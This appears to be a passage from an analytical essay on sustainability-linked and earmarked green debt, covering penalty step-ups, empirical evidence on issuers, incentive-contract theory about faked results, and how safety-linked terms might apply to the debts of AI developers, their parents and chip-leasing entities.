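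Lenders have made the same point explicit for loans. The LMA revised its model terms in August 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA* explains that breaching a sustainability provision, or misstating sustainability information, is not by itself a default under the general clauses. Slaughter and May's *Loan Market Association launches draft provisions for sustainability linked loans* reports that, under the original version, a breach sets the sustainability adjustment to the margin at its highest level. If breaches last long enough, or the borrower repeatedly fails to deliver its compliance certificates, the lenders can vote to remove the loan's sustainability-linked label.

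This protects borrowers from the cross-defaults that Hunt worried about with green bonds, but it also lets them choose to miss their targets. If cutting emissions would cost a borrower much more than the step-up, it can pay the step-up and carry on emitting.

### When the step-up changes a decision

A borrower that cares only about money will act when

step-up avoided + other benefits of acting > cost of acting

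For the power company, the step-up comes to $5 million over the last two years. Suppose it could reach the target by refitting some of its plants for $8 million. The interest saving alone would not justify the refit. If the refit also saved $4 million of fuel, the benefits would total $9 million and the company should go ahead.

Here the step-up made the refit worthwhile, since the refit cost $8 million and saved only $4 million of fuel. If it had saved $9 million, the company would have done it anyway, and if it had saved only $2 million, the step-up would not have been enough. The step-up therefore matters only for measures whose cost, minus their other benefits, is between zero and $5 million, which is a narrow range for a company that borrows a billion dollars at a time.

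The sum also assumes that the refit guarantees success and that the company would otherwise certainly miss. Berrada and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, which leaves out other benefits, the manager makes the effort if

G × (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + R) > f

where G is the penalty, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of reaching the target with and without the effort, R is the interest rate over the period and f is the cost of the effort. Suppose the refit raises the power company's chance of success from 40% to 90%. Ignoring the discount for time, it now saves an expected $2.5 million of interest rather than $5 million. Adding $4 million of fuel gives $6.5 million, and the refit is no longer worth $8 million. The step-up would have to exceed 40 basis points to restore the incentive.

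The formula also implies that a company certain to hit or certain to miss its target has no financial reason to try harder, however large the penalty. The incentive is greatest when the outcome is in doubt and the company's effort can determine it.

Investors who care about the environment may pay more for the bond because they expect it to reduce emissions. In the model, this doesn't change the condition under which the company acts. The company receives the higher price when it sells the bond, before it decides whether to act, and keeps the money either way. Only payments that depend on the result affect the decision.

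Some of those payments may lie outside the contract. Michaël Soued, a portfolio manager at Ostrum Asset Management, told Sustainable Investor that current penalties are too small for large companies with plenty of cash, and that the real deterrent is more expensive borrowing in future. This is plausible, since a company like Enel regularly returns to the bond market. But he gave no figure for it, and fund managers who buy these bonds have some incentive to believe it. Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, made a more modest case to IPE, which was that the bonds commit companies to report progress that some might not otherwise disclose.

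### Whether issuers improve faster

*Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that more than 250 bonds had a target date in 2025, up from roughly 24 the year before. Four of the 17 bonds that Richardson's institute analysed in 2024 missed their targets. An executive at the fund manager PIMCO told Sustainable Investor that most bonds with a 2025 date appeared to be on track. These numbers suggest that not all the targets were trivial. But a success rate cannot show whether the debt had any effect, because a company that met its target may have done so without it.

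Berrada and colleagues made a more direct attempt by comparing 100 companies that had issued sustainability-linked bonds with companies that had not, before and after the issue. Their main finding was that issuers decarbonised about seven percentage points a year faster afterwards. The average company in the data was improving by about 6% a year, so issuers roughly doubled the usual pace.

The seven points refer to emissions intensity, which here means emissions divided by revenue. The evidence on total emissions is much less clear. After controlling for fixed differences between companies, the researchers found that issuing a bond had no significant effect on the level of emissions. The yearly changes mostly suggested faster cuts, but not reliably.

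The choice of intensity matters because revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to the climate. Many issuers are utilities and producers of basic materials. If electricity prices jump, a utility's emissions per euro of revenue fall even if it burns the same amount of coal. The main regressions control for general changes from year to year and for lasting differences between industries or companies, but apparently not for a price boom in one industry in one year, so such booms could account for some of the seven points.

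Selection is probably the bigger problem. Issuers were larger and more indebted than other companies, had higher emissions relative to revenue, and were more likely to have issued green bonds before. Berrada and colleagues tested whether issuers were improving faster before they sold their bonds and found no significant difference. The gap opened in the year after the sale. This is only partly reassuring, because it means the bonds are unlikely to have simply gone to companies with a better record.

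The test on past trends cannot rule out that the bonds went to companies with better plans. For example, a utility that has decided to close its largest coal plant next year has flat past emissions, expects a large drop, and can issue a sustainability-linked bond at almost no cost. It would pass the test and then show a large improvement after the sale. The market's rules encourage this kind of borrower. ICMA wants targets to be consistent with the issuer's existing strategy, and the LMA's guidance says the loan reflects or supports that strategy rather than forming a central part of it.

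The size of the effect also suggests selection. Berrada and colleagues consider their result consistent with an average penalty large enough to induce effort, though they acknowledge that they cannot observe what the effort cost. If a step-up of about 25 basis points doubled the pace of improvement, the extra cuts must have been remarkably cheap. The researchers also found a stronger effect at more profitable companies, which could afford more investment, but such companies could also afford more ambitious plans before considering a bond. Selection probably explains most of the seven points, but it need not explain all of them, since a public, dated target may well help managers defend a plan against budget cuts.

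### What investors pay for the promise

Berrada and colleagues also tested whether investors pay a fair price. For each bond they used the yields on comparable ordinary debt to calculate two prices. The lower one assumes that the company is certain to reach the target, so it never pays the step-up, and the upper one assumes that it is certain to miss. Then

mispricing level = (issue price − lower price) / (upper price − lower price)

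If comparable debt yields 5%, the power company's bond has a lower price of 100 and an upper price of about 100.40. A price of 100.20 corresponds to a level of 0.5, which roughly means investors see an even chance of a miss. A level above 1 means they paid more than the bond would be worth even if the penalty were certain, and a level below 0 means they paid less than they would for an ordinary bond.

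Of the 146 bonds for which the researchers could calculate this, 36% came out above 1 and 53% below 0. Only about a tenth had a price that made sense as a probability. Investors may be bad at pricing these bonds, but the measure is also very sensitive to the estimated yield on comparable debt. An error of 10 basis points in that yield would move the power company's bond price by about 0.43, more than the distance between the two limits. The measure does contain some information, since the bonds that looked overpriced tended to do worse over the next 20 trading days. But the 36% is weak evidence that a third of issuers overcharged.

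Other estimates of how much this debt saves the borrower vary widely. Kim (2025), in *Financial Incentives for US Corporate Green Bonds*, found yields about 50 basis points lower on 103 sustainability-linked bonds in the US market. Ul Haq and Doumbia cite a matched comparison by Kölbel and Lambillon that put the saving at 29.2 basis points, against an average step-up of 26.6. On a five-year, $1 billion bond with a test after three years, those averages would save the company $14.6 million and cost it at most $5.3 million, so it would gain even if it changed nothing. Berrada and colleagues report a study by Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers that found a difference of only 1 to 2 basis points in later trading.

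Investors may accept a lower starting rate partly because they expect to receive the step-up later, and Berrada and colleagues warn that studies that ignore this will exaggerate the saving. On the power company's bond, though, even a guaranteed step-up is worth only about 10 basis points a year. The rest of a 50-point gap would have to come from investors' preference for the label or from imperfect matching between bonds. *Beyond Green Claims*, by Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, reports an even larger effect. In its data on 850 bonds, moderately stronger enforcement terms are associated with spreads 70 to 75 basis points lower, while more precise targets make no difference. It makes sense that investors value enforcement more than description, but 70 basis points is nearly three times the usual step-up, so the estimate probably reflects more than the contract terms.

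Lefournier starts from the opposite assumption, that professional investors pay nothing for good intentions. A sustainability-linked bond carries the same credit risk as the company's other bonds, so it should offer the same expected return. The starting rate can then be lower only by what investors expect to collect in penalties:

discount ≈ chance of missing × step-up × share of the bond's life with the step-up

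A ten-year bond might pay an extra 25 basis points in its last four years if the company misses its target. With an even chance of a miss, the expected penalty averaged over the bond's life is 0.5 × 25 × 0.4, or 5 basis points a year. Lefournier doubts that any executive would change an investment plan for that.

The company's incentive should come from the difference in what it pays between hitting and missing its target. In the same example, that difference is 10 basis points a year, or $10 million on $1 billion over the ten years, while the 5 basis points are the average saving on the cost of capital. The larger figure is still small compared with the cost of rebuilding a power system, so his practical conclusion holds.

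Lefournier mainly argues that neither side wants the obvious remedy, a larger step-up. The company would risk a large interest bill on top of the bad publicity if it missed its target. The investor would be betting on an outcome that the company controls, and might be embarrassed to profit from the company's failure. Companies and investors therefore settle on small penalties and easy targets, which are safe for both but achieve little.

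The investor's half of this argument seems weaker than the company's. Investors can assume that the company will reach its target and price the bond like an ordinary one. They lose nothing by this, and they collect a bonus if the company misses the target. But the company then pays the ordinary rate and carries the whole risk of the penalty without compensation. It would agree only if it gained something from proving that it was serious about the target. Berrada and colleagues model this case, in which committed companies accept a cost that others would refuse. Such companies exist, but they need the incentive least.

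### How borrowers can weaken the contract

A borrower can reduce the force of its promise without falsifying any results. There are five well-known ways to do it:

- An easy target, close to what the company already expects to achieve, makes it unlikely that the step-up will ever apply.
- A late observation date leaves few interest payments for the step-up to raise.
- Early repayment allows the company to retire the debt before the higher rate starts, or soon afterwards.
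- A recalculated baseline, for instance after a merger, can make the same emissions look like a bigger improvement.
- A small step-up can cost less than the measures that would avoid it.

Ul Haq and Doumbia looked for late target dates and early repayment in 208 bonds issued by the end of 2021. On average, the target date fell 57% of the way through the life of bonds with a step-up, compared with 36% for bonds that rewarded success with a lower rate. A step-up 25 basis points larger went with a target date later by 11% of the bond's life, or about a year on a ten-year bond. The later date left less time for the higher rate to apply, which offset part of the extra penalty. Companies with high emissions also chose later dates.

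Sustainability-linked bonds were also three times as likely as corporate green bonds to allow early repayment, and five times as likely as conventional bonds, according to *Making Sustainability-Linked Bonds More Impactful*, a summary from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. The first date on which the company could repay often fell close to the target date. Some companies may have included the option for reasons unrelated to the target, since those with weak credit ratings used it most and commonly ask for it in ordinary bonds too. Investors can still require a company that repays early after missing its target to pay the remaining step-up in full.

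Recalculation is the hardest of the five to forbid, because a company that buys a competitor needs a new baseline. ICMA asks issuers to state in advance when they will recalculate, and the LMA's 2026 terms limit renegotiation to events likely to have a material effect on the indicator or target. BloombergNEF's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* describes two variations on the small step-up. Some of the largest bonds start paying it only years after the observation date, and others cap the total amount paid.

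Bond investors seem to have lost patience with sustainability-linked bonds. Beaudoin (2026), of the advisory firm ISS-Corporate, cites ICMA estimates that these made up only 3% of labelled bonds by volume in 2025. Sustainability-linked loans were about 40% of labelled loans. Lefournier would not be much reassured by the loans' larger share, because a bank that wants a margin of 100 basis points can set it at 95 and add a step-up of 5, which brings it to 100 when the borrower misses its target. An outsider who sees only the step-up cannot tell this arrangement from a real penalty.

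## When to pay for actions and when to pay for results

A lender that wants cleaner electricity can pay a utility to build wind farms, or it can pay for lower emissions. Wind turbines are easy to count but are only a means to lower emissions, and to measure emissions the lender usually has to rely on the utility's own figures. Economists were studying this kind of choice, mostly in research on wages, decades before the first sustainability-linked bond.

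### Rewards and neglected work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The standard model of pay could not represent this concern because it gave the worker only one task.

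Holmstrom and Milgrom let the worker divide effort among several tasks, some of them easier to measure than others. The employer pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance. With only one measure, the employer looks for the reward that maximises

B − C − ½rα²v

where B is what all the work is worth to the employer, C is its cost to the worker, r is the worker's dislike of risk and v is the amount of random noise in the measure. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on luck. The worker decides how to divide the effort after seeing α. A higher α draws effort to the measured task, partly by taking it from the others, so B can fall even while measured performance rises.

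The reward for a measurable task should therefore be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists and the worker would respond strongly to it. Similarly, a power company that can lower its interest bill by cutting emissions might pay for the cuts by skimping on maintenance or on keeping a river clean. The lender would then be worse off even though the company reported its emissions honestly.

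Cheating is a separate problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Their model can include cheating as another activity, one that raises measured performance without benefiting the employer.

An employer can also get more work on a task by restricting what else employees may do. A salesperson on commission loses money by running personal errands during working hours, so they need fewer rules against it than an official on a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that constraints are substitutes for performance incentives, and that employers should rely on them most where performance is hard to measure. An earmark is such a constraint, but it is weaker than a ban on errands, which gives the employer the hours back. If a lender bans spending on gas plants, the utility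 may just pay for them from another account.

### Why most contracts ignore most results

Allen and Gale (1992), in *Measurement Distortion and Missing Contingencies in Optimal Contracts*, examine why payments rarely depend on many events in practice, although standard theory suggests they should. Financial securities, for example, typically do not tie payments to accounting figures.

Allen and Gale's explanation for fixed payments assumes that people can manipulate the measurements and that neither side knows what type of party it is dealing with. Suppose a borrower proposes a loan that gets cheaper when the borrower reports high profits. The lender can't tell whether the borrower expects high profits or is good at producing high figures. With a fixed payment, no borrower gains by distorting the figures, and proposing one reveals nothing about the borrower. Under these assumptions, the parties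 settle on a fixed payment.

This explains ordinary debt well, but it doesn't help a lender who cares about emissions. If a borrower owes the same interest whatever it does, the debt gives it no reason to build anything green.

### A reward of 5 and two prices for faking

An example with invented numbers illustrates the borrower's side of the problem. A lender pays 5 if the borrower reports that it has met a target. Meeting the target costs the borrower 4, and faking it costs either 6 or 1.

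| What the borrower does | Its gain if faking costs 6 | Its gain if faking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the real improvement | 1 | 1 |
| Fakes the improvement | −1 | 4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If faking costs 6, the borrower makes the improvement and the contract works. If faking costs 1, the borrower fakes it, and the lender pays 5 without getting the improvement. Doubling the reward to 10 would not help, because it adds 5 to the gain from both faking and improving. Once the reward is large enough for the borrower to act, the borrower picks whichever option is cheaper.

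The lender can do more by raising the manipulation cost, which includes the risk of getting caught as well as the money spent. Suppose faking takes effort worth 1, and a borrower caught by an auditor loses the reward. The borrower will be honest only if the auditor catches more than 60% of fakes. If a borrower who is caught must also pay a fine of 5, a detection rate above 30% is enough.

A lender who foresees the faking will ask for 5 more in interest from the start, which leaves the faking borrower with a loss of 1. The borrower would be better off with ordinary debt, and might gain from a contract that removed the temptation to fake. For instance, if the improvement is to install filters that an engineer can inspect, the lender can use an earmark and pay 5 for the filters. The borrower then installs them and keeps 1, however cheaply it could have faked the emissions figures. The earmark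 is a good deal for the lender only if the filters work.

### The model of green debt

Barbalau and Zeni (2021), in *The Optimal Design of Green Securities*, put ordinary, earmarked and performance-linked debt into a single model. The borrower is a company that cares only about profit. The lender is an investor who values a dollar's worth of environmental benefit as much as a dollar. The company borrows to replace old equipment and can pay extra for a green version, which earns the same revenue. The environmental benefit of the green version is

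benefit = a + σz

where a is the scale of the green investment and z is luck, meaning how well the technology turns out. The number σ sets how much luck matters. Luck averages zero, so each unit of a produces one unit of benefit on average. The lender can verify a if the company pays for an outside check when it borrows. Only the company ever learns z, and it learns this after borrowing. It can exaggerate z, but larger exaggerations cost disproportionately more.

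With ordinary debt, the company never makes the green investment, because it costs money and brings in none. With earmarked debt, the company commits to the investment when it signs, pays for verification, and gets a fixed interest rate that is lower by the full expected benefit. With performance-linked debt, it commits to nothing in advance, but its interest falls by a dollar for each dollar of benefit it reports.

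If the company cannot exaggerate, performance-linked debt is always best, partly because it saves the cost of the check but mainly because the company can wait to learn whether the investment is worthwhile. Suppose the green investment costs 1 and is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing. Under an earmark, the company must invest before it knows the outcome, so the average gain is 2 − 1 = 1, or 0.8 after paying 0.2 for the check. Under a performance-linked contract, it waits and invests only in the good case, for an average gain of half of 3, or 1.5. The average environmental benefit is 2 under both contracts, but the performance-linked one achieves it with half the spending on average. In the full model, performance-linked debt can produce a higher or lower environmental benefit than an earmark, but the benefit minus its cost is as high as a fully informed planner could make it.

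This comparison slightly favors performance-linked debt because it leaves out the cost of checking the results. Barbalau and Zeni argue that these checks resemble an ordinary audit and cost less than certifying a project in advance, but are also less reliable.

If the company can exaggerate its figures, it does, and the lender expects this and raises the starting interest rate by enough to offset the average exaggeration. The company therefore gains nothing overall. But exaggerating still saves it money after signing, so it spends money on making the figures look better. It even makes some green investments that are not worth their cost, because they give it more to exaggerate. The company bears these losses through its interest rate, which is why it may prefer an earmark.

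If faking results is expensive enough, the company always chooses performance-linked debt. If faking is cheap enough, it chooses an earmark when the check costs less than the project's average net gain, and ordinary debt when the check costs more. This last case matters in any field where both results and actions are hard to verify, though summaries of the theory tend to leave it out.

The influence of luck is less obvious, because performance-linked debt does best when luck matters a moderate amount. If luck hardly matters, the company learns little by waiting, so an earmark costs it almost nothing. If luck matters a great deal, the company can exaggerate so much that performance-linked debt becomes too expensive. Barbalau and Zeni use this to explain why both utilities and banks favour green bonds. A utility can measure much of its emissions at its own chimneys, while most of a bank's emissions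 come from the companies it finances. Barbalau and Zeni acknowledge that the pattern depends on assuming that exaggerating is no more expensive when the outcome is more uncertain.

### Why a combined contract can do better

Barbalau (2025) presented a newer version of the theory, *The Optimal Design of Green Debt*, at a seminar in Toulouse. In this version, the company can produce environmental benefits through tangible projects or intangible effort. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Barbalau and Zeni give solar panels as an example of a project and using less energy as an example of effort. A lender can write a contract about solar panels, but it is much harder to write one about how carefully managers look for wasted electricity, so the lender has to encourage that effort by rewarding results.

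The new version has three main results:

- If nobody can manipulate the results, the best contract pays for results, because this rewards both the projects and the effort.
- If manipulation costs nothing, the best contract pays for projects, because the reported results are worthless as evidence.
- If manipulation is possible but costly, the best contract combines the two, with one payment that depends on the results and another that depends on carrying out the projects.

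The last case is probably the most common in practice. A simplified calculation, which is not Barbalau and Zeni's own derivation, shows why a combination helps. Suppose the lender values each dollar's worth of energy saving at a dollar, and that both saving and faking get steadily more expensive the further the company goes. If θ is how fast the cost of real saving rises and ψ is how fast the cost of faking rises, then

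best reward per dollar reported = ψ / (ψ + θ)

When faking is free, ψ and the best reward are both zero. When faking is nearly impossible, the best reward approaches a full dollar. If the two costs rise equally fast, the best reward is 50 cents. In that case, a full-dollar reward would lead the company to waste as much on faking as its real savings were worth after costs, so the contract would produce no net benefit.

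Suppose the company could also install solar panels that cost $8 million and bring $10 million of environmental benefit. At 50 cents per dollar of benefit, the reward for results would be only $5 million, so the company wouldn't install them. Raising the reward would get the panels installed but would also lead to more faking. The lender can instead add a separate payment of a little over $3 million for installing the panels. An inspector can count panels, so this payment gives the company no extra reason to inflate its results.

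Few such contracts exist, although the Austrian utility Verbund sold one in 2021. Barbalau and Zeni say they are rare because negotiating and monitoring two sets of promises is costly and complex. That is plausible for a step-up of 25 basis points, where legal and auditing fees could easily offset much of the benefit.

The newer version also gives a different reason why utilities favour green bonds, which is that they have plenty of tangible projects and little scope to improve through effort. But utilities, especially Enel, have also been among the main issuers of sustainability-linked bonds. The theory doesn't account for Enel, which did the most to create that market, though it may describe the average utility well enough.

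### What a borrower reveals by choosing

The 2021 version has no combined contract. In it, Barbalau and Zeni argue that earmarked and performance-linked debt exist side by side because companies differ in ways lenders cannot see. They assume that companies good at making real improvements are bad at faking them, and vice versa. If lenders could tell companies apart, the best would generally choose performance-linked debt, middling ones earmarked debt and the weakest ordinary debt.

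If lenders cannot tell honest companies from those that exaggerate, the honest ones switch to earmarked debt. Suppose an honest company never exaggerates and a dishonest one exaggerates by 2, so the lender adds 1 to the interest of both. With the numbers used earlier, choosing an earmark costs the honest company 0.5 in lost flexibility and 0.2 for the outside check. The total of 0.7 is less than the extra 1 in interest, so it chooses the earmark. The lender can then infer that the borrowers who still want performance-linked debt are the ones who exaggerate. In an abstract for a later version of the paper, Barbalau and Zeni (2024) state that weak companies issue performance-linked debt to profit from manipulation.

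Choosing performance-linked debt could easily be a sign of a good borrower instead. Barbalau and Zeni contrast their result with earlier work by Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi on loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's performance. In that model, nobody can manipulate the performance measure, and the best borrowers choose performance-linked debt to prove their quality, much like the committed companies that Berrada and colleagues describe. So a lender has to know how easily borrowers can manipulate the measure before it can infer anything from their choice of debt.

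Barbalau and Zeni looked for signs of their version in 1,847 green debt securities, 334 of them performance-linked, that 661 companies issued between 2017 and 2021. They found that companies that issued performance-linked debt had a higher cost of real improvement and a lower cost of manipulation. Performance-linked bonds also had lower credit ratings than earmarked ones and saved their issuers less interest.

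This is fairly weak support, because nobody can observe either cost directly. Barbalau and Zeni estimate the cost of improving from a company's past emissions relative to its assets. But a company with high emissions may have the cheapest cuts still to make, such as closing an old coal plant. They estimate the cost of manipulation indirectly, from the gap between a company's overall sustainability rating and whether it has a formal environmental management system. Credit ratings mainly measure the risk of not being repaid, which has little to do with honesty about emissions. Kim's estimate of the interest savings also suggests the opposite conclusion.

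The theory does not easily explain what has since happened in the market. By 2021 performance-linked debt made up about 45% of corporate sustainable debt, and Barbalau and Zeni suggested that green bonds had dominated the early years because measurement was so poor. If so, better measurement should have favoured performance-linked bonds, but their sales have collapsed. Perhaps investors learned that borrowers could game the targets more easily than anyone had thought. That would fit the theory. But nobody observes how easily borrowers can game the targets, and the theory is hard to test if changing that one assumption lets it explain both the rise and the fall.

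### How real contracts differ from the model

In the model, earmarked debt binds the company to make the green investment, whereas most actual green bonds let the issuer change its mind. The model also assumes that the company would not have made this investment with ordinary debt, so all of it is additional. A green bond that only refinances old projects does not fit that assumption. *Green Bond Financing*, a working paper from the Rotterdam School of Management, proposes splitting each green bond into an ordinary bond and a separate green certificate, so that the certificate's price would show how much investors think the environmental benefit is worth, even if that is very little.

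The case for paying for actions also depends on the action producing the benefit. The model assumes that it does on average, and that everyone knows by how much. This is reasonable for a wind farm, since engineers can predict its output reasonably well. Even then, *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* notes that rising emissions elsewhere in the company can mask the reduction from the project. The assumption is much less safe for research or staff training, where the borrower may spend the money as promised and achieve nothing. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company hired 50 scientists, but not whether they will discover anything.

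Performance-linked debt also gives stronger incentives in the model than in practice, because the model cuts the company's interest by the full value of the benefit it reports, while real step-ups are small. A small reward gives a company little reason to cheat, so even if researchers found almost no faking among today's issuers, it would be risky to assume that borrowers would stay honest under a step-up 20 times as large.

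Debt may not be the right place for the reward. In *Sustainability-Linked Debt and ESG Executive Compensation*, Adachi-Sato and Osano (2026) point out that managers make the effort, and that a company's owner can tie their pay directly to environmental results. In their main model, a fixed interest rate is then enough for a company that sells bonds to the public, provided the project earns enough when it succeeds. Investors care about how much effort the managers will make and how much the bonds will repay, and the owner can set these separately.

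The answer changes if the owner negotiates with a single fund and cannot commit to the managers' pay in advance. Once the fund has lent the money, the owner would give the managers weaker environmental incentives than the owner and the fund would have chosen together. Linking the interest rate to environmental results gives the owner a reason to keep those incentives strong. Adachi-Sato and Osano therefore expect performance-linked debt to be most useful for privately negotiated borrowing by companies with weak governance. When they add unexpected shocks to their model, performance-linked debt becomes necessary in public markets too if the owner cannot commit to the managers' pay.

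Linking managers' pay to results does not solve the problem of faking. A manager whose bonus depends on reported emissions has the same temptation to falsify them as a company whose interest rate depends on them, and perhaps a stronger one, since the money goes to the person who prepares the figures.

### Two questions for any field

The choice of contract depends mostly on how hard the result is to fake and how reliably the funded action produces it. The table shows what the theory suggests for each combination, with an everyday example.

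| | The action reliably produces the result | The action may achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Faking the result is costly** | Pay for results, or combine the two if some faking remains possible. Example: a wind farm with an independently read meter. | Pay for results. Example: a campaign to get staff to save electricity, judged by the electricity bill. |
| **Faking the result is cheap** | Pay for the action. Example: insulating homes, where the company estimates the savings itself. | Use ordinary debt, or pay for better measurement first. Example: ethics training, judged by the company's own survey. |

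A lender should ask both questions about a particular result and a particular action, because the answers can differ within one company. A utility's wind farm and its ethics training, for example, belong in opposite corners of the table. The lender should also consider the size of the planned reward when asking them, since a company that wouldn't bother to fake a measure for $5 million may do so for $100 million.

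## What AI developers borrow, and which company owes the money

A safety term in a debt contract binds whoever signs the contract, and in AI the signer is often not the company that trains the models. Developers borrow some money themselves, but parent companies also borrow for whole groups, and separate companies borrow to buy chips and data centres that they rent to developers.

### Developers that borrow in their own name

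Anthropic opened its accounts to the public on 26 October 2026, when it filed to list its shares. At the end of June it owed $6.2 billion, all of it to Amazon, according to Dong (2026), in the Chinese-language *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*. The debt consists of convertible notes, which the holder can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, value those shares at about $152.8 billion at the November offering price, nearly 25 times the sum owed. Amazon has little reason to care what interest such notes pay, so for the purpose of pricing safety they are closer to shares than to debt. (Xu, in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, puts Anthropic's debt at the same date at zero, presumably by leaving the convertible notes out.)

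Anthropic's bank debt is more conventional. In September a group led by Morgan Stanley agreed a five-year revolving credit facility of $15 billion, which lets the company borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit. According to Dong, the banks hold collateral but must release it if at least two major rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade (BBB- or better). The interest margin is 75 basis points with an A rating and 125 with a BBB-, a difference of $75 million a year if Anthropic draws the full amount.

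That formula works like performance-linked debt, with creditworthiness as the indicator. A safety indicator would add one more adjustment to the formula, which Anthropic and its banks already use.

Anthropic has also signed a deal that is close to a perfect earmark. The chip company Broadcom has committed to buy up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, on terms described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes can only cover the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment, and Broadcom never hands over any cash, so Anthropic cannot spend the loan on anything else. But the money is still fungible, because each dollar of rent that a note covers frees a dollar of Anthropic's own cash for other uses. Cape Fear Advisors puts the rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, and the notes could cover about a third of it.

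The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. The 400-basis-point difference is 16 times the usual step-up on a sustainability-linked bond. A supplier with enough bargaining power can evidently negotiate a large penalty into a developer's debt.

Less is public about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It obtained a $4 billion credit line in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*. Bank of America added $520 million in July 2026, its first loan to the company, according to an unnamed source cited in Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). That loan brought the total above $5 billion, according to TMTPost's *美国银行转向支持OpenAI*.

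Some of the debt that funds OpenAI is owed by its investor SoftBank. In September, SoftBank took a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from around 20 banks, which Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) connects to SoftBank's funding of OpenAI. The banks could require SoftBank to spend the money on OpenAI shares, but SoftBank cannot promise how OpenAI will test its models because it does not control OpenAI.

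### Parent companies

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026), dated 2 March, names SpaceX as the borrower and Bank of America as the banks' agent. In June SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds. Dong notes that it had told investors it was committed to an investment-grade rating, and that all three major agencies then gave it one.

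Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, also pay for AI with group-wide income and ordinary corporate bonds. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet sold about $25 billion the following month.

A parent can make promises about a developer it owns, because it controls what the developer does. SpaceX could agree to pay its lenders more if Grok failed a safety target. But those lenders rely on its rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI for repayment, and under the sustainability-linked rules, the indicator should be material to the whole business. AI safety would easily meet that standard at Anthropic, but less easily at SpaceX. Fungibility is a problem for earmarked debt here too, because a parent can easily move cash among its businesses.

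### Companies that own the chips and buildings

Companies that train no models often owe the largest AI debts. In a deal called Big Sky, a separate entity raised $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs most of the debt. According to Xu, only about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which is repaid after the rest, exposes investors to Anthropic's credit risk. The junior debt yielded about 8.5% and the senior debt 5.75%.

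An earmark works well for such an entity because lenders can check that it bought the chips. Tying the interest rate to Anthropic's conduct is much harder. If the rate rose because one of Anthropic's models failed a safety test, the chip-owning entity would pay the extra interest, and Anthropic would bear none of the cost unless the lease passed it on or Anthropic had guaranteed the debt. Senior lenders would also have little reason to ask for such a term, since Broadcom repays them if Anthropic cannot.

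The next deal may rely more on Anthropic. *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a proposed $60 billion chip financing that includes $18 billion of junior debt. If the junior debt again depends on Anthropic's credit, the share of the lending directly exposed to the company would rise from about 13% to 30%.

Data centres follow the same pattern. Stack, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, was seeking a loan of about $5.9 billion in July (Stanciuc, *Blue Owl's Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan*, 2026). Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of a $27 billion data-centre venture in Louisiana, with Meta as the tenant. The chip maker Nvidia might guarantee a $250 billion loan for a planned OpenAI data-centre campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*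 (2026). The lenders would then rely heavily on the credit of Nvidia, which has no say in how OpenAI trains or releases its models.

| Who borrows | Example | Who signs | What an earmark can reach | Whose safety record can set the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility | Anthropic | Any of its spending, including safety research | Anthropic's |
| A parent company | SpaceX's $25 billion bond | SpaceX | Spending anywhere in the group | xAI's, because SpaceX controls it |
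| An owner of chips or buildings | Big Sky, $35 billion | The chip-owning entity | Chips | Nobody's, unless Anthropic also signs |

### Green labels on data centres

Data-centre companies already use both earmarked and performance-linked debt for environmental purposes. Equinix has sold green bonds since 2020, and AirTrunk has a sustainability-linked loan.

Alphabet, the parent of a frontier developer, has also sold earmarked debt. In August 2020 it issued $5.75 billion of sustainability bonds as part of a $10 billion sale. The eligible purposes ranged from energy efficiency and clean power to affordable housing and support for small businesses, a list broad enough that AI safety research would not have looked out of place on it.

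These deals show that companies close to AI know how to track proceeds and report on indicators. They are weaker evidence that a safety indicator would work. A data centre operator runs the cooling and reads the electricity meter, so it can improve its energy efficiency and prove that it has done so. But it usually doesn't know what its tenant's models are doing, and the tenant would probably object if it tried to find out.

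### The bargaining position of lenders

A safety-linked interest rate fits naturally only on loans to the developer or its parent, and developers do not depend much on such loans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its share sale and still had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale then raised $81.3 billion. A small part of that went to existing shareholders. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. The share sale and the suppliers' purchases together come to about seven times the $15 billion credit facility.

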